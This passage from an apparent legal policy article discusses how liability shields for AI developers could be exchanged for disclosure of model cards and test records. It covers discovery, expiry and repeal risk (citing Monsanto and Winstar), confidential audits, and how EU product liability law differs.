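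Immunity can also end a patient's case before she sees the files that would show the developer broke the condition. The securities law that protects forecasts partly addresses this problem. When a company asks for judgment under that law's safe harbor, the court pauses the exchange of evidence, except for evidence about whether the safe harbor applies.

An AI statute could go further by requiring the developer to prove that it met the condition before the court considers immunity. The developer would hand over the unredacted model card and the test records for the version that injured the patient. A court order could keep those files from competitors. A developer that had lost or deleted the records would not receive immunity, which would give developers a reason to keep them.

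### Expiry and withdrawal

Congress can repeal a liability shield after a developer has published information to earn it, and competitors will still have that information. The developer in the earlier example accepted $55 million in disclosure costs for a shield worth $80 million. If the benefit comes evenly over four years and the costs come at the start, a repeal after two years leaves the developer $15 million worse off. The shield must last at least two years and nine months for the developer to break even. A developer that doubts the shield will last that long should decline, or ask for a larger privilege.

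A fixed term reduces this doubt and makes legislators reconsider the trade when the term ends. By then a mandate may cover the same documents, or the product may have turned out to be more dangerous than they expected. The pesticide law in *Monsanto* set such terms. For ten years, the agency could not use a company's data to assess a competitor's product without the company's permission. For the next five, the competitor could use the data if it offered to pay.

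Without a fixed term, a developer would have little protection against repeal, because courts presume that a statute sets policy without promising to keep it forever. A signed agreement can offer more protection. In the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favorable accounting treatment. Congress changed the rules in 1989, and some of the banks collapsed. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. A state that negotiated individual terms with AI developers could face similar claims if it later changed the law.

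If the government promises to keep a developer's safety tests confidential and later decides to publish them, the developer is in the same position as Monsanto was with the data it submitted from 1972 to 1978. The Court did not let Monsanto block disclosure, but left it free to seek compensation afterwards. Confidential audits therefore need terms that state from the start when the regulator may warn the public.

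A training exemption is the hardest privilege to withdraw, because the developer still has a model it trained lawfully. A repeal could require licenses for future training and let existing models stay on the market for a set period. Developers ordered to delete those models would have a much stronger claim that the government had undermined investments it had encouraged.

### How EU law differs

European courts would mainly ask whether a disclosure duty is proportionate. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property, business and expression, but lets legislators limit these rights for a legitimate purpose if they go no further than necessary. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release a drug company's clinical study report with limited redactions. The company had not shown specifically how the release would harm it, which was also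 the weakness in xAI's trade secret claim.

EU law restricts liability shields much more. A new directive covers products, including software, that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even without proof that they were careless, and it bars member states from limiting or excluding that liability. France could not offer a developer immunity for such an injury in return for a model card unless the EU changed the directive. Once an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
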